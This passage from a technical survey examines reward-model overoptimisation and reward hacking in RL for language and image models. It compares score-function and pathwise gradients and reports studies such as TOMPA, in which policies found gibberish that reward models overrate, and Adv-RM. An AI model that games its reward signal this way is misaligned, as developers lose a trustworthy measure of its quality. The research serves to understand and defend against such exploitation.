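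A search restricted to real tokens can be much less effective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would overrate. The search used the reward model's gradient to guide token swaps, much as AutoPrompt does. After 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the reference language model. That is a modest gain for a method with full access to the reward model's weights. A longer or better search might have found more, but having the gradient doesn't guarantee quick exploitation.

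### Which tokens an update can raise

Suppose that a response is a single token, that token X has a probability of 0.001, and that the reward model overrates X by 10 points compared with every other token. X doesn't appear in 99.2% of groups of eight responses. GRPO and the leave-one-out baseline both make the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the gradient on X's logit is exactly zero in those groups. X can still become more likely, but only indirectly, because the tokens share weights and an update that favours one token also affects similar ones.

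A straight-through update changes X's logit whichever token the policy draws. If the reward model's slopes correctly predict the 10 points, the gradient is about 0.01 on every draw.

The score-function gradient on that logit also averages 0.01, but it is about 10 in one draw out of 1,000 and almost zero in the rest. So the two methods exploit X at the same average rate, and sampling only makes the timing irregular.

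The difference between sampled and relaxed updates matters more when the overrated texts are so rare that a training run never samples them. The relaxed gradient on any one rare token is also tiny, but the reward model's slope may favour thousands of them, and the update raises the probability of all of them at once. But the slope can mispredict how real tokens score. The relaxed update then raises the probability of tokens that don't score well, so it optimises the reward poorly and doesn't exploit the reward model quickly.

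Score-function training can go wrong even on the text it samples. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking often starts when a sampled response's advantage has the wrong sign. If the reward model slightly overrates a below-average response, that response's advantage can be positive, and the update then reinforces a bad answer. Their method gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's last layer. In most of their settings, it produced better policies than the alternatives they tried, which is consistent with their assumption but doesn't prove it.

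### Exploitation under score-function training

Branwen's PPO runs kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one note or a short phrase. Early in the project, this happened within about 3,000 iterations on two consumer GPUs. Raising the KL penalty delayed the collapse and made it more abrupt, but didn't prevent it.

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train policies against an early version of their reward model, with different KL penalties. As the policies moved further from the supervised model, people's ratings first rose and then fell, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250. Over a summary of about 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so each token was typically about 150 times as likely as under the supervised model. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude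 stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with an obscene complaint and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent follow nearly the same pattern. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still give the rough gist of each post. The policy had learned a template in bad internet English, which is unusual text but far from random tokens.

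Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall more precisely by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

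$$R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

with separately fitted constants for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for PPO and $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the policy could go further before its quality declined.

Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It uses no gradient, and even with $n = 60{,}000$ its KL divergence from the initial model is only about 10. Yet its gold score also peaks and then falls as $n$ grows, so ordinary sampling can find some of the texts that the proxy overrates.

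A reward can be exploited even if it has no derivative. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-$n$ to optimise ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality peaks and then falls with methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fitted those results well.

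Part of the shortfall in these experiments is milder than exploitation in the usual sense. If a proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, a response whose proxy score is one point above average is on average better by only

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of a point. This slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality.

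### Training a policy to find the reward model's errors

Some evidence supports the claim that score-function training reaches the worst texts late. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. These policies often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting.

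Bukharin and colleagues then changed the objective but kept a score-function gradient with a leave-one-out baseline. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards responses that the target reward model scores above normal and a second reward model scores very low. Human judges compared 50 pairs of responses for each method. An attack succeeded if the target reward model preferred the attacking response and the judges preferred the other:

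| Target reward model | Ordinary objective, over-trained | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

The first of these models gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Both columns come from policies that write discrete tokens, so discreteness can't explain the difference between the columns. Ordinary training usually misses these responses because it can more easily reach higher-scoring text of reasonable quality from its starting point.

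Bukharin and colleagues also added about 1,000 of the adversarial responses to the reward model's training data as rejected answers, retrained the model, and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but their best performance was only slightly higher and the procedure took three times the compute. The method can't find errors that both reward models share.

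### Gibberish that scores above good answers

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes the influence of fluent language. Its method, TOMPA, replaces each token the policy generates with another before the text reaches the reward model. The replacement rule stays fixed throughout training and turns the policy's fluent sentences into nonsense. One version shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other looks up one model's token numbers in another model's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, using only the reward model's scores and no KL penalty.

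They attacked two reward models from the Skywork series, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama-based one had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. These are the average scores:

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| TOMPA, another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 16.86 |
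| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, the Llama-based reward model scored all 800 test responses higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. The responses consisted of repeated fragments of code and several languages. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18.15, well below the score for random tokens, and training raised the average by almost 62 points.

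Neither the discrete output nor the score-function gradient prevented an extreme form of exploitation. Using only scores, GRPO also achieved far more than the gradient-guided search by Kwa and colleagues, though the reward models differed and GRPO probably used much more compute. So score-function training can find gibberish that a reward model overrates, provided the starting policy produces text that training can move toward higher scores.

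In ordinary training, the starting policy practically never produces such text. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their reference model, or about $10^{-582}$ as a probability, so no training run will sample it by chance. The pretrained prior is therefore most plausibly the main protection against gibberish. Sampling matters because it restricts training to text that the prior makes likely. It protects much less against text that the reward model overrates and the prior already makes fairly likely, such as Stiennon and colleagues' template.

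TOMPA doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the prior and how much from the KL penalty, because Zhang and colleagues removed both at once. They report no run that kept ordinary text but dropped the penalty, or that replaced the tokens but kept the penalty. The pretrained policy may also have helped the attack. A language model repeats itself and mostly uses a small part of its vocabulary, and both patterns remain after a fixed replacement of tokens. A policy that started by sampling uniformly from all tokens might not have found any exploit.

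### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty discourages text that is improbable under the reference model. The best gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ and unscaled scores, that advantage would offset a difference of about 260 nats in log-probability at the KL-penalised optimum, or 0.13 nats per token in a 2,048-token response. If each token of the gibberish were 10 nats less likely than ordinary text, the gibberish would need an advantage of about 2,000 points. The advantage needed in practice would be lower, because language models soon assign higher probability to a phrase that keeps repeating, but it would probably still be far above 26 points.

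However, the penalty limits only how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that, at a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can also fail completely. This happens when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Suppose this probability is $t^{-3}$. A policy can behave like the reference model except that it writes texts with errors above $t$ with a total probability of $1/t$. This adds at least 1 to the average reward, and its KL divergence is at most

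$$\frac1t \log\frac{1/t}{t^{-3}} = \frac{\log t^2}{t}.$$

This KL divergence is 0.014 nats for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00003 nats for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The policy can gain unlimited reward with a KL divergence near zero by writing the extreme texts slightly more often. Its real quality hardly changes, because it almost always behaves like the reference model. If the probability of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 1 nat however large $t$ was.

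The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds. Sampling could slow exploitation here. In the example with $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the reference model writes the extreme texts with probability $10^{-18}$, so a score-function method would have nothing to reinforce unless slightly overrated texts led towards them step by step.

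The reward models tested in the paper seem to have light tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The text found by gradient-guided search was also too improbable to be a good exploit. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 and gain about 0.019 in average reward. (The paper gives 0.026, which doesn't match its own inputs.) Keeping only the top one in 630,000 ordinary responses has about the same KL divergence and, if scores are normally distributed, would gain nearly five standard deviations. TOMPA's scores are consistent with light tails, because a tail is heavy only if rewards grow quickly compared with how improbable the texts are.

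Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of quality as well as light-tailed, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell instead. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent, because a reward model may overrate features that people dislike.

The amount of preference data limits how much KL divergence is worth spending, whichever gradient spends it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ human comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

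$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $p = 1$, 300,000 comparisons justify a budget of only about 13 nats, and doubling the data adds 0.7. Their experiments with best-of-$n$ and with reweighted samples fit the predicted shape closely. PPO uses more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so these numbers don't transfer directly to it. But the bound covers every policy, so a more efficient gradient could reach the limit sooner and could not raise it.

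### The missing experiment

A direct test would train one policy with each gradient against the same reward model and score both with an independent measure of quality. Nobody seems to have run this test. GRADE had no independent measure. In the closest comparison, between DiffRO and GRPO on speech, GRPO deteriorated first. This is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but the two methods optimised different rewards and the comparison did not match their KL divergences.

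Gao and colleagues' synthetic setup would suit such a test. A large gold model would label the preference data, and a smaller proxy that shares the policy's vocabulary would supply the reward. All runs would start from the same pretrained model. One set would use a leave-one-out score-function gradient and the other a straight-through Gumbel-softmax, each with several random seeds and separately tuned settings. Responses of 50 to 100 tokens would keep the relaxed gradient practical to compute. The gold model and human judges would then score text sampled as discrete tokens at many points in each run.

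Researchers should compare the runs at equal proxy score as well as at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a poor measure of how hard different methods have optimised, because a policy can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, or a short way in one that affects it greatly. Much of the KL divergence from a biased relaxed gradient might come from movement that doesn't affect the reward, so the method could look safe only because it optimised badly. If the relaxed policy had a lower gold score at the same proxy score, its gradient would be steering it towards the reward model's errors. If both policies had the same gold score at each proxy score and the relaxed policy just got there faster, stopping it earlier would remove the difference.

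This would still change the gradient and the relaxation together. A third set of runs could test discreteness itself by using a score-function gradient on a policy with continuous outputs. Repeating all the runs with and without the KL penalty, and with TOMPA's replaced tokens, would measure how much of the protection comes from the penalty and how much from the pretrained prior.

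## Image generators, where both gradients can be used

Image generation is the closest substitute for that experiment. An image consists of continuous numbers, so researchers can train the same generator on the same reward model with either gradient, without needing a continuous relaxation. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a practical handbook, sorts methods for training image generators on rewards by which gradient they use.

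### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the studies use versions of Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise $x_T$ and removes the noise in about 50 steps. At each step, a network with weights $\theta$ reads the noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt, and predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in the image. The program uses this prediction to estimate the finished image, then mixes a smaller share of the predicted noise back in:

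$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat x_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

The fixed numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the shares of image and noise at each step. In this version the only randomness is in the starting noise, so the finished image is a smooth function of that noise and the weights. A pathwise gradient needs nothing more. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image, and a differentiable decoder turns the result into pixels.)

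### Backpropagating through the denoising steps

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which scores a finished image and backpropagates the score through the denoising steps. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar method, AlignProp, at about the same time. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that storing the activations for all the steps would take about 1 TB of GPU memory for a single image. Training only a small set of added weights halves this, and recomputing activations during the backward pass brings it down to 15 GB.

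Using the whole path turned out to be a poor choice. Clark and colleagues varied the number of final denoising steps that the gradient passes through. They trained on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of images:

| Steps in the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
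| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

The gradient exploded as the path grew longer. The 50-step gradient is exact, unlike relaxed gradients in text, whose bias can multiply along the chain. Gradients through fewer steps are biased because they ignore how the weights affect the earlier steps, but they still worked better. Training through only the last step changes the whole image because every step uses the same weights.

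An older method, ReFL, stops at a random late step and scores the estimate $\hat x_0$ instead of a finished image. It reached 0.343, compared with 0.354 for a version of DRaFT that adds fresh noise to the finished image and averages several one-step gradients.

Prabhudesai and colleagues got the opposite result about path length. For each update, AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of steps between 0 and 50, which produced higher reward than always using one step or ten. But when they always used all 50, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Different training settings may explain the disagreement, since Clark and colleagues found that much tighter limits on gradient size substantially improved their 50-step version.

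### Treating each denoising step as an action

A score-function method needs probabilities, so it uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Each $x_{t-1}$ is then a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ and standard deviation $s_t$, and each denoising step is an action, as each token is in text. The gradient of a step's log-probability is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \frac{1}{s_t^2}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(x_t)\big)^{\!\top}\big(x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t)\big).$$

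Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO) sums these over all steps and multiplies the total by the reward, with clipping like PPO's. DPOK is a similar method with a KL penalty. Many newer image generators are *flow models*, which learn a velocity that carries noise towards an image. Their usual sampler is deterministic, so Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add noise to it, then apply GRPO to groups of images generated for the same prompt.

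The score-function estimate can be much noisier than the pathwise gradient. Suppose one step draws $d$ numbers, the trainable parameters are their means, and the reward is linear. The pathwise gradient is then exact on every draw, while the score-function estimate, with the average reward as its baseline, has a total variance of $d+1$ times the squared length of the gradient. Stable Diffusion 1.4 works with 16,384 numbers per image, but in a real network they all depend on shared weights, which changes the ratio.

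### Which gradient raises the reward faster

Pathwise training was much faster in both direct comparisons. Clark and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor that rates pictures from 1 to 10, with the names of 45 animals as prompts. DDPO reached 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images, and DRaFT was more than 200 times faster. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same four GPUs. (They appear to multiply HPSv2 scores by ten.) The original model already scored 2.74 on those prompts, so this compares the time to make a very small gain. The results on new prompts after 100 epochs are more informative:

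| Model | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

When AlignProp was trained on HPSv2, human raters preferred its image quality to DDPO's in 82.4% of comparisons and thought its images matched the prompt better in 63.6%. So at least some of the extra reward reflected better images.

DDPO is weak by the current standards of score-function training. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a later version of HPSv2, using the same number of images for each method. DDPO raised the score from 0.173 to 0.275, GRPO raised it to 0.378, and the paper's own PPO method, which has a value network built from the generator, raised it to 0.391. Pathwise training's speed advantage over DDPO is therefore probably larger than its advantage over newer score-function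 methods.

Score-function methods also work with rewards that have no derivative. GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.20 to 0.96 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects the prompt asks for. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes an alternative in which a network learns a differentiable approximation of such a reward.

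### What exploitation looks like

Both kinds of training eventually produce high-scoring pictures that look alike. DRaFT's pictures of animals improved at first, then became nearly identical. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues randomly switched off 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor, but the pictures still converged. Their models also drew detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, and a reward for images that are hard to compress produced an octopus with more than eight arms. When Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues used DRaFT on a larger model in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), its pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn lost their variety of poses and backgrounds.

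Liang and colleagues describe similar failures under score-function training. With preference rewards, the model starts to repeat styles, colours and layouts. With GenEval as the only reward, it draws the right objects but simplifies the background or leaves it out. Adding a preference reward restored richer scenes and delayed the problem but did not eliminate it. *TMPO* (2026) and *iADD* (2026) also report that score-function training of diffusion models reduces diversity.

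Even deliberate attacks through the generator produced recognisable pictures. Clark and colleagues trained a model to draw a mouse that an image classifier would label as a cat, and the resulting images showed mouse-shaped animals with cat-like textures. The gradient changed the generator's weights rather than the pixels directly, so the pretrained generator still shaped the result. This is consistent with the view that the pretrained prior protects against gibberish in text.

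### Exploitation per step and per unit of reward

Claims that pathwise training exploits a reward model "more" can mean two things, which a simple identity separates:

$$\frac{\text{quality lost}}{\text{training step}} = \frac{\text{quality lost}}{\text{reward gained}} \times \frac{\text{reward gained}}{\text{training step}}.$$

Suppose one method gains a point of reward in 1,000 steps and another in 10, and both lose 5% of their diversity per point. After 1,000 steps the faster method looks far less diverse, but stopping it after 10 steps removes the difference. If the faster method lost 10% per point, it would be less diverse at every level of reward, and stopping early wouldn't remove the difference.

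In theory, the two methods should have similar losses per unit of reward for images. With the same noisy sampler, the full pathwise gradient and the score-function gradient have the same average, because both estimate the gradient of the same expected reward. If training averaged out the noise and took very small steps, both methods would change the weights in the same way. Without a penalty, they would also share the same optimum, which Jena and colleagues prove is again a policy that produces only the highest-scoring image. Any difference at equal reward must therefore come from practical choices, such as truncating the gradient, the size of the updates or the sampler.

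### Comparisons at equal reward

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe score-function methods as less prone to overoptimisation than pathwise ones, but slower to learn. They trained models on one reward and tracked their scores on others. However, at an aesthetic score of about 7, their sample pictures from both AlignProp and DDPO had noticeably saturated styles, backgrounds and sunlight.

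Another of their results suggests that the type of gradient doesn't by itself determine how well a model does on rewards it wasn't trained on. When they increased the updates per epoch from 2 to 100 in DDPO, which uses a score-function gradient, it learned faster but did worse on the other rewards at a given training reward. Their own score-function method, TDPO, also makes 100 updates per epoch but learns a separate reward for each denoising step. They found that it did better on the other rewards than DDPO or AlignProp.

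A later comparison contradicts that last result. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, trained several score-function methods until each reached an aesthetic score of 7. They then measured ImageReward, a preference model that none of the methods had trained on, and the average visual difference between images. Their own addition, AdaScope, skips the earliest and latest denoising steps during training:

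| Method | Hours to reach 7 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 | 0.97 | 0.581 |
| DPOK | 14.8 | 0.79 | 0.623 |
| TDPO | 9.5 | −0.47 | 0.412 |
| DDPO with AdaScope | 5.2 | 1.03 | 0.672 |
| TDPO with AdaScope | 4.4 | 0.07 | 0.604 |

Here TDPO did far worse than DDPO on ImageReward, although Zhang and colleagues had found it better on the same measure. The two teams used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, but a reversal this large suggests that these comparisons depend heavily on implementation. AdaScope also more than halved the training time while losing less quality, so faster learning doesn't have to mean more exploitation per unit of reward.

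(The same paper blames "reward backpropagation" for making reward hacking worse. It uses the phrase for giving every denoising step the final score, as DDPO does, so this is not a criticism of pathwise gradients.)

The effect of a KL penalty is also disputed. Liang and colleagues found that it mainly slowed training, and that runs with and without it showed similar exploitation once they reached similar rewards. This agrees with what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for text, but Liang and colleagues judged exploitation by how the images from score-function runs looked and gave no numbers. *TMPO* likewise argues that limiting the distance from the reference model does little for diversity, because the objective still favours a few high-scoring outputs.

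In the table, DPOK, which has a KL penalty, kept more diversity than DDPO at the same aesthetic score, though its ImageReward was lower. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found more diversity with DPOK. At an aesthetic score of about 6, diversity was 0.643 for DPOK and 0.601 for DDPO, compared with 0.646 for the original model. The two methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not fully explain the difference in diversity.

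Clark and colleagues compared three ways to limit exploitation in pathwise training. They trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, another preference model. Shrinking the added weights after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original, worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. So the loss per unit of reward can vary even with the same gradient. Jena and colleagues found that penalty strengths that worked well for the larger Stable Diffusion XL made Stable Diffusion 1.4 break down.

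When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore instead, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. The rest of that gain isn't necessarily exploitation, because the two reward models may measure different qualities. Both reward models also started from the same pretrained network, so they may share errors that this test can't reveal.

There is strong evidence that pathwise training exploits reward models faster per step, but only weak evidence that it does more damage per unit of reward. Neither of the numerical comparisons that Yan's teams made at equal reward includes a pathwise method.

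### What carries over to text

Score-function training collapses on continuous images as well as on discrete text, so a score-function gradient doesn't prevent exploitation in either setting.

The argument that both gradients follow the same average path doesn't apply to text, because it requires an exact pathwise gradient and text has only biased substitutes. A relaxed gradient could therefore lead a language model to different text at the same reward, and we can't tell from the image studies whether that text would be better or worse. Image reward models also receive ordinary images, so they avoid the problem of token mixtures.

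The speed advantage would probably also be smaller for text, because a noisy image sampler perturbs thousands of numbers at every step, while many of a pretrained language model's tokens are nearly certain.

A gradient through only the last denoising step is useful for training an image generator because that step can adjust the whole picture. Developers can't shorten the gradient's path in the same way for a language model, because its last step chooses only the last token.

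## Reasoning in continuous vectors instead of tokens

The derivative vanishes at a sampled token because of the sampling, so a model that doesn't sample while it reasons avoids the problem, at least until it writes its answer. Reasoning models normally write a *chain of thought*, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer. In *latent reasoning*, the model passes itself continuous vectors instead, and these vary smoothly with its weights. Most researchers who train latent reasoning on rewards have still added random noise to the vectors and used a score-function gradient, although the setting seems well suited to pathwise gradients.

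### Three kinds of continuous model

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the network's last hidden vector back in as the next input instead of computing logits from it. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that Coconut takes a fixed number of these steps, six in the paper's tests. The program then inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

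*Beyond Imitation* (Zheng and Lee, 2026) describes how Coconut learns to reason in continuous vectors. Training begins with written solutions. In stage $k$, the program replaces each of the first $k$ written steps with one or more vectors and trains the model to predict the remaining text. Backpropagation carries the gradient of that text's log-probability through the vectors. So Coconut uses a pathwise gradient, but it is the gradient of a reference solution's likelihood rather than of a reward.

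Other models feed back soft tokens, since a mixture of tokens might let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Butt and colleagues cite a proof that, for a network of $n$ points, a two-layer transformer needs about $n$ continuous steps to work out which points are connected, compared with $n^2$ written steps. But Wu and colleagues found that models not trained on mixtures mostly follow the most likely token in each one.

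In the third kind of model, the output itself is continuous. ELF and the model in *LangFlow* (2026) start with random noise at every position of a text and gradually turn it into token embeddings, much as an image generator removes noise from a picture. ELF chooses tokens only at the end.

### A right-or-wrong reward on a differentiable chain

Suppose a model turns a question $x$ into a chain of vectors $h_\theta(x)$ without any randomness, then draws an answer $a$ in ordinary tokens. A program checks the answer and returns a reward $R(a)$ that has no derivative. The gradient of the average reward is still

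$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_a\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, h_\theta(x))\big].$$

The derivative on the right includes the effect of the weights on $h_\theta$, so it passes back through every reasoning step. This combines a score-function gradient for the answer with a pathwise gradient for the reasoning, which is possible even though the reward's derivative is missing and the answer is discrete.

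Reasoning in continuous vectors has two drawbacks. The backward pass is slow because it is sequential. The model also reasons the same way each time it gets the same question, so its attempts differ only in the wording of the answer. If the reasoning determines the answer, every attempt earns the same reward, and the model can't learn from comparing them.

### Adding noise to soft tokens

Butt and colleagues note that a chain of soft tokens is deterministic and differentiable, and that one could in principle backpropagate through all of it. They set this aside because of technical and memory problems and add Gaussian noise to each soft token $h_t$ instead:

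$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \sigma\,\epsilon_t.$$

Each noisy vector is now a random draw with a known probability density, so it can play the part of a sampled token. The loss is

$$-R(a)\,\Big(\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde h_t \mid \tilde h_1,\dots,\tilde h_{t-1}) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde h)\Big),$$

and, apart from a constant, each term of the sum is $-\|\tilde h_t - h_t\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$. When a chain leads to a better answer than the others, the update moves each mixture toward the noisy vector that replaced it. For example, let two equally likely tokens A and B have embeddings 1 and −1, so that the mixture is 0, and let the noise move it to 0.4 with $\sigma = 0.5$. The derivative of the log-density with respect to the mixture is $0.4/0.25 = 1.6$. The mixture changes at a rate of 0.5 with A's logit, so an advantage of 1 gives that logit a gradient of 0.8.

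The program treats the noisy vectors as fixed when it computes the update, so it can process all the steps in parallel, as it would with written text. This allowed chains of up to 512 vectors, compared with Coconut's six.

Butt and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using 32 attempts per problem and a leave-one-out baseline. They compared ordinary tokens with soft tokens and with "fuzzy" ones, which are almost exactly real embeddings plus noise. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems that Llama 3B solved after training on similar problems. All the models wrote ordinary tokens in the test:

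| Training | One attempt, likeliest tokens | One attempt, sampled | At least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 25.2 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary tokens | 49.1 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Fuzzy tokens | 48.5 | 37.3 | 81.5 |
| Soft tokens | 44.5 | 38.9 | 82.2 |

Across models and datasets, the three methods performed about equally well on a single attempt when the model always chose the most likely token. Soft and fuzzy training usually did better over 32 attempts. In the table, this advantage comes from preserving abilities the untrained model already had, some of which ordinary training lost. The clearest case was Llama 8B trained on grade-school problems, whose single-attempt score on MATH-500 fell from 44.4% to 20.2% after training with ordinary tokens but was 44.7% after training with soft ones.

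The comparison over 32 attempts also uses one sampling temperature. Ordinary training made the models' predictions more concentrated, which helps when sampling a single attempt but reduces variety across attempts. Caccia and colleagues had shown with text GANs that comparing models at a single temperature can be misleading when they differ in this way.

Models generally did best when they wrote ordinary tokens at test time, even if they had trained on soft ones. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that mixtures make better reasoning steps. They suggest that noisy mixtures are a gentler way to train a model that will write ordinary tokens at test time.

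### SofT-GRPO: the noise as the action

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, object that noise added to an embedding doesn't determine which token probabilities the model should change. A vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so many different changes in the probabilities could produce the same vector, and some noisy vectors match no mixture of token embeddings. *SofT-GRPO* instead adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities, $g_i = \log p_i + \epsilon_i$, and forms the next input with a Gumbel-softmax.

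Researchers usually choose the Gumbel-softmax because it lets a reward's gradient through, but Zheng and colleagues don't use it for that. They treat the noisy values $g$ as the model's action, and the mixing that follows as part of the environment. The action has a known log-density,

$$\log \pi_\theta(g) = \sum_i \big[-(g_i - \log p_i) - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\big],$$

and GRPO multiplies its gradient by the advantage, as it would for a token.

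The derivative with respect to $\log p_i$ is $1 - e^{-\epsilon_i}$. After a good answer, the update therefore favours tokens that drew high noise. In the earlier three-token example, where the noise was 0.37, 1.50 and −0.19, the gradients on the logits of A, B and C are 0.01, 0.48 and −0.50. An ordinary draw of B would give −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33. At the temperature of 0.1 that Zheng and colleagues use, B makes up almost all of the mixture, so the difference between the gradients on A and C comes only from the noise.

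This extra noise is largest when the language model is confident. With $n$ candidate tokens, the average squared length of the gradient on the logits is $n - 2 + n\sum_i p_i^2$, compared with $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ for an ordinary token. If there are five candidates and one is nearly certain, that is about 8 instead of nearly 0. SofT-GRPO mostly avoids this case because it keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A token above 95% is then the only candidate, and its gradient is zero. When Zheng and colleagues removed the 95% rule, training collapsed. They attribute this to inputs unlike anything the model had seen in pretraining, but the noisier gradient may also have contributed.

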